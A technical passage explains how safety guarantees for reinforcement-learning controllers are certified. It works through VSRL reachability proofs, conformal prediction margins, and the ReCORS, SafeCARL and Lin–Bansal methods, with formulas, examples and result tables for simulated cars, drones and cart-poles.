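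Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies so that such proofs succeed. Their method, VSRL, starts with a short horizon K and gradually extends it. The training objective combines reward, safety in simulated runs and the verifier's bounds. Training repeatedly returns to starting states that violated the constraint or came close.

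A chain of 50 policies and models can exceed the memory of a graphics processor, so VSRL verifies it in stages. It bounds the state after the first few steps, then uses those bounds as the starting region for the next few. The bounds can include combinations of position and speed that no run reaches, which loosens the final result, but training also shrinks the bounds.

If one policy cannot be verified from every starting state, VSRL groups the remaining starting states by the type of violation and trains an additional policy for each group. When a run begins, the agent looks up the policy verified for its starting state. A car that had to avoid moving obstacles needed two policies, and a drone flying among fixed obstacles in two dimensions needed four.

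The table compares VSRL with the best result from five other safe methods. The horizon is the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state in a chosen region.

| Task | VSRL horizon | Best other horizon | VSRL reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a lane | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoid moving obstacles in a car | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Fly in 2D among fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
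| Fly in 2D among moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Fly in 3D among fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The horizons exaggerate the difference in lane following. RESPO, one of the other methods, was proved safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, and its horizon was 7 only because of the remaining 0.2%. A missing proof does not mean that a policy is unsafe. With moving obstacles in 2D, the verifier could not prove a standard Lagrangian method's policy safe over 50 steps from any part of the starting region, yet 99.6% of sampled starts were safe. Part of VSRL's advantage is that its policies are easier to verify, because it trains for tight bounds and the other methods do not.

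The proofs only cover steps up to K. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than proving that the system never leaves a safe set. In tests from sampled starting states, however, their policies had no violations over full 500-step runs.

The proof assumes that the neural dynamics model is exact, which is the larger limitation when the true dynamics are unknown. If the model overestimates a car's braking power, a verifier can correctly prove that the modelled car stops before a wall that the real car would hit. More precise verification would not help, because the error is in the model.

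### Measuring the model's errors

Conformal prediction can account for that mistake by using errors the model has already made. In its most common form, *split conformal prediction*, an engineer trains the model on some data and sets aside the rest for calibration. Suppose the model predicts nine stopping distances that were not in its training data, and its errors, from smallest to largest, are

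0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 m.

For n calibration errors and an accepted miss rate α (unrelated to CROWN's slopes), the margin q is the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the engineer accepts a miss rate of 20%, this is position 8, so q is 0.9 m. A predicted stop of 14 m then becomes an interval from 13.1 to 14.9 m, which contains the true distance with a probability of at least 80%.

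This holds because, if the tenth stop takes place under the same conditions as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, and so has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The argument does not require an accurate model, smooth dynamics, or the bound B that a Gaussian process needs. A poor model only makes the interval wider. The argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the ten stops carries no information. Nine stops on a dry road followed by one on a wet road violate this assumption.

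Higher coverage requires more data. With nine errors and a miss rate of 5%, the formula uses the tenth smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval at this miss rate requires at least 19 errors.

For safety, the intervals have to hold at every step of a run. One approach divides the allowed miss rate among the steps. With 50 steps and a total of 10%, each step gets 0.2%, so with 1,000 calibration runs the margin at each step is the second-largest error at that step. Cleaveland and colleagues instead score each run by its largest weighted error over all steps and calibrate that single score.

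### How ReCORS trains a policy to pass the check

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines these intervals with reachability. Its method, ReCORS, needs no prior knowledge of the dynamics, which may be random. ReCORS first trains a neural dynamics model on random actions, then updates it with data from the current policy while a standard model-free algorithm improves the policy's reward.

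The model's training gives more weight to state variables that could cause a violation. On the cart-pole task, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 m of the centre. If each limit counts once, the formula gives the angle a weight of 1/0.2 + 1 = 6 and the position a weight of 1/2.4 + 1 ≈ 1.4. Velocities have no limit, so their weight is 1.

During training, ReCORS uses another neural network to estimate the margins, because sorting errors to find a margin does not give a smooth quantity to optimise. The training objective penalises the policy when the predicted path, widened by these margins, comes too close to the unsafe states. The required horizon starts short and grows by one step whenever the policy passes the check, or after a fixed number of training rounds.

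After training the policy, Ma and colleagues calibrate the real margins on 1,000 fresh runs. They then draw 2,000 new starting states and predict a path from each. Suppose the predicted pole angle after 30 steps is 0.12 radians. With a margin of 0.05, the angle could be as large as 0.17 and the step passes, but with a margin of 0.1 it could reach 0.22, which exceeds the limit, and the start fails. They can check simple limits such as this by looking at one variable at a time, and use α,β-CROWN for more complicated ones. The calibration compares predictions with true states at each horizon, so the margin at step 30 includes the error that has built up by then.

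ReCORS was tested on seven tasks: cart-pole, lane following, a 2D drone, a 3D drone, a Safety Gymnasium car with 72 inputs, a running robot with a speed limit, and a second 2D drone task with moving obstacles and a required minimum distance. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO, and each algorithm was run with ten random seeds.

In the cart-pole task, no baseline had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS had one for at least 50 (2.5 seconds). RESPO and CRPO matched ReCORS's verified horizon in the first 2D task and the 3D task, but only because their drones learned to stay almost in place, which earned very little reward. On the running robot, CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than ReCORS but were less safe. ReCORS also had very few violations in tests much longer than the verified horizon.

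As with VSRL, the baselines were not trained to pass this check, so some of their policies may be safer than their guarantees suggest. ReCORS had weaker guarantees without the extra weights on safety-critical variables, which suggests that the guarantees depend on the training method as well as the check.

### What the ReCORS bound certifies

If V of the N new starting states pass, the theorem states that the probability of a safe run is at least

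(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the limited number of test states. The factor 1 − α allows for runs that leave their intervals, and 1 − δ allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the experiments, the square root is 0.03. If every state passes, the bound is

0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83

Even if every test state passes, the bound therefore allows up to 17% of runs to fail. Testing more states would hardly help, since the last two factors alone limit the bound to 0.855. A smaller α would raise the bound but also widen the intervals, so fewer states might pass. Reducing δ to 0.01 would raise the bound to 0.86 with no drawback.

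An engineer can get a much stronger result by running the policy. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all finish without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.15% and n = 2,000, that chance is about 5%. So 2,000 real runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in at most about 0.15% of runs. Sixteen runs without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that at least 83% of runs are safe.

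In its final test, ReCORS only predicts what would happen from 2,000 states, so it does not need real runs from them. Calibration still takes 1,000 real runs. If none of these fails, they are enough on their own to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%.

The reachability check is still useful because it shows how close the predicted path comes to the limit and at which step. Someone who knows only that a run succeeded can't tell whether the pole nearly fell. ReCORS can use this information from the check to improve the policy before it fails. The check also identifies which starting states fail, so an engineer can keep the robot from starting in them.

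### Which runs the intervals cover

The ReCORS theorem assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over starting states. Suppose a car starts on a dry road in 90% of runs and on ice in the other 10%. Intervals with a 10% miss rate could miss every icy run and still have the correct average coverage, so a start on ice could pass the check and end in a crash.

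Average coverage still gives a bound on the overall failure rate, but the calculation has to change. A run is safe if its starting state passes and the true path stays inside the intervals. If a fraction x of all starts would pass, average coverage ensures that at least a fraction x − α of all runs meet both conditions, whereas the theorem uses the product x(1 − α). For x = 0.97 and α = 0.1, both formulas give about 0.87, so the cap on the bound barely changes. With the same α, the product is 0.45 and the difference is 0.4 for x = 0.5, while for x = 0.1 the difference is zero and certifies nothing. A statement about one particular starting state would need a stronger guarantee than average coverage.

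The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes how much coverage varies between sets with a Beta distribution. The nine stops above give an average coverage of 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 65%. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 1 point, so the variation hardly matters.

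A more serious problem is that the calibration applies only to the policy that produced the data. If the policy drove at 10 m/s during calibration and an update makes it drive at 20 m/s, the car reaches states where the model may be much less accurate. Every update therefore requires new calibration runs. For the same reason, the ReCORS guarantee covers the finished policy but not its training, which starts with random actions. Ma and colleagues say their main limitation is a different one, the assumption that the agent can observe the whole state perfectly.

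### Adjusting the margin during learning

*Adaptive conformal prediction* updates the margin after every step, so the agent can use it while the policy and the model are changing. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive conformal prediction with a control barrier function in a method called SafeCARL.

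SafeCARL starts with a rough physical model and learns a correction to it. The model is *control-affine*, meaning that the predicted next state depends linearly on the action, although it can depend on the present state in a complicated way. A planner proposes an action, and a filter finds the closest action that satisfies

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(present state) + S

where h is the barrier function, κ limits how quickly it may fall, and S is the conformal margin. With κ = 0.7, a present value of 1 and a margin of 0.05, the predicted next value must be at least 0.35. The linear dependence on the action keeps this calculation fast, at about 0.4 milliseconds on the cart-pole task compared with 2.5 for a model without it.

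After each step, the agent compares the true result with its prediction. The rule for the miss rate α that sets the next margin is

new α = α + η (target − miss)

where η is a step size, and miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target is 0.02 and η is 0.05. After a miss, α falls by 0.049. The agent then uses a higher-ranked error as its margin, so the margin grows. After a step without a miss, α rises by 0.001 and the margin shrinks or stays the same. (Zhou and colleagues describe the second case as enlarging the interval, which is the opposite of what their formula does.) One miss cancels the effect of 49 steps without one, so the rule balances when 2% of steps are misses.

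Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of misses = target + (first α − last α) / (ηT)

If α stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks as T grows, so the share of misses approaches the target even if the data are not exchangeable. Keeping α in that range requires an infinitely wide interval whenever α falls to zero, and a filter with an infinite margin would reject every action.

SafeCARL's safety theorem instead states that the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The long-run average does not support this, because with a target of 2%, a car may have 20 misses in 1,000 steps, and all of them could occur while it brakes near the wall. Ordinary conformal prediction would give a per-step guarantee if the data were exchangeable, but Zhou and colleagues point out that online learning easily violates that assumption. Even a valid 2% limit per step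 would be weak over a whole run. If misses were independent and occurred at that rate, the chance of at least one in 50 steps would be 64%.

A miss does not necessarily cause a violation, because h can fall faster than the condition allows and still be positive. This may partly explain why the experiments went much better than one would expect from these figures. Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole learning process 100 times on a simulated cart-pole and 100 times on a drone, and counted a repetition as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode.

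| Method | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% safe | 0% safe |
| Barrier function without a margin | 19% safe | 0% safe |
| SafeCARL | 100% safe | 98% safe |

The versions in the last two rows differ only in how they handle uncertainty, so comparing them gives good evidence that the margin helps. With 100 repetitions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% for the cart-pole and 6% for the drone, at 95% confidence.

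Unlike ReCORS, SafeCARL was safe during training in these tests, but it started with more knowledge. Its rough model had the right equations but the wrong masses and lengths, and the drone's model also left out the wind. Zhou and colleagues also supplied the barrier function. The method works only if some action within the motor's limits satisfies the constraint at each step, a condition that is harder to meet as the margin grows.

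### Correcting a learned safe set in simulation

A similar statistical correction can make a neural safety value more reliable. If the network's estimates were exact, every state with a value above zero would be safe. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) keep the network but raise this threshold to account for errors in its estimates. They sample states that the network marks as safe and simulate its safety policy from each one. If any runs fail, they raise the threshold to the highest estimated value among the starting states of the failed runs. They repeat this with fresh samples until none fail, which usually takes three or four rounds.

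To ensure that at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe, except with probability β, each round needs

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + 1)

samples. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10^−16, N is 75,683. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m, and Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped the network's training early. The correction took four rounds and raised the threshold from 0 to 0.37 m.

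A single badly wrong estimate can force the threshold up and exclude many safe states. Their 2023 paper therefore allows some failures. If k of N sampled states fail, the unsafe fraction is at most ε with confidence 1 − β when

Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure fraction is ε. With k = 0 it is (1 − ε)^N, the formula for test runs without a failure. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction gives exactly this bound. For three cars avoiding one another, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the share of states in the safe set from 0.56 to 0.81.

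The network can also be retrained on the simulated results, with a thousand times more weight on errors that overstate a state's safety. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the original network had no usable safe set at a level of 99.99%. After retraining, the certified set covered 19% of the states.

These corrections need a simulator. In one example with the three cars, the calculation used 3,684,118 simulated runs, and the 731 that failed would have been crashes on real roads. If the agent can simulate only with a learned dynamics model, the result again describes that model rather than the real system.

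The certified percentage also depends on how the engineer samples the states. If 0.02% of the safe set is actually unsafe, a state drawn at random from that set is very unlikely to be unsafe. But a policy that drives as close to the wall as the network allows may visit unsafe states far more often.
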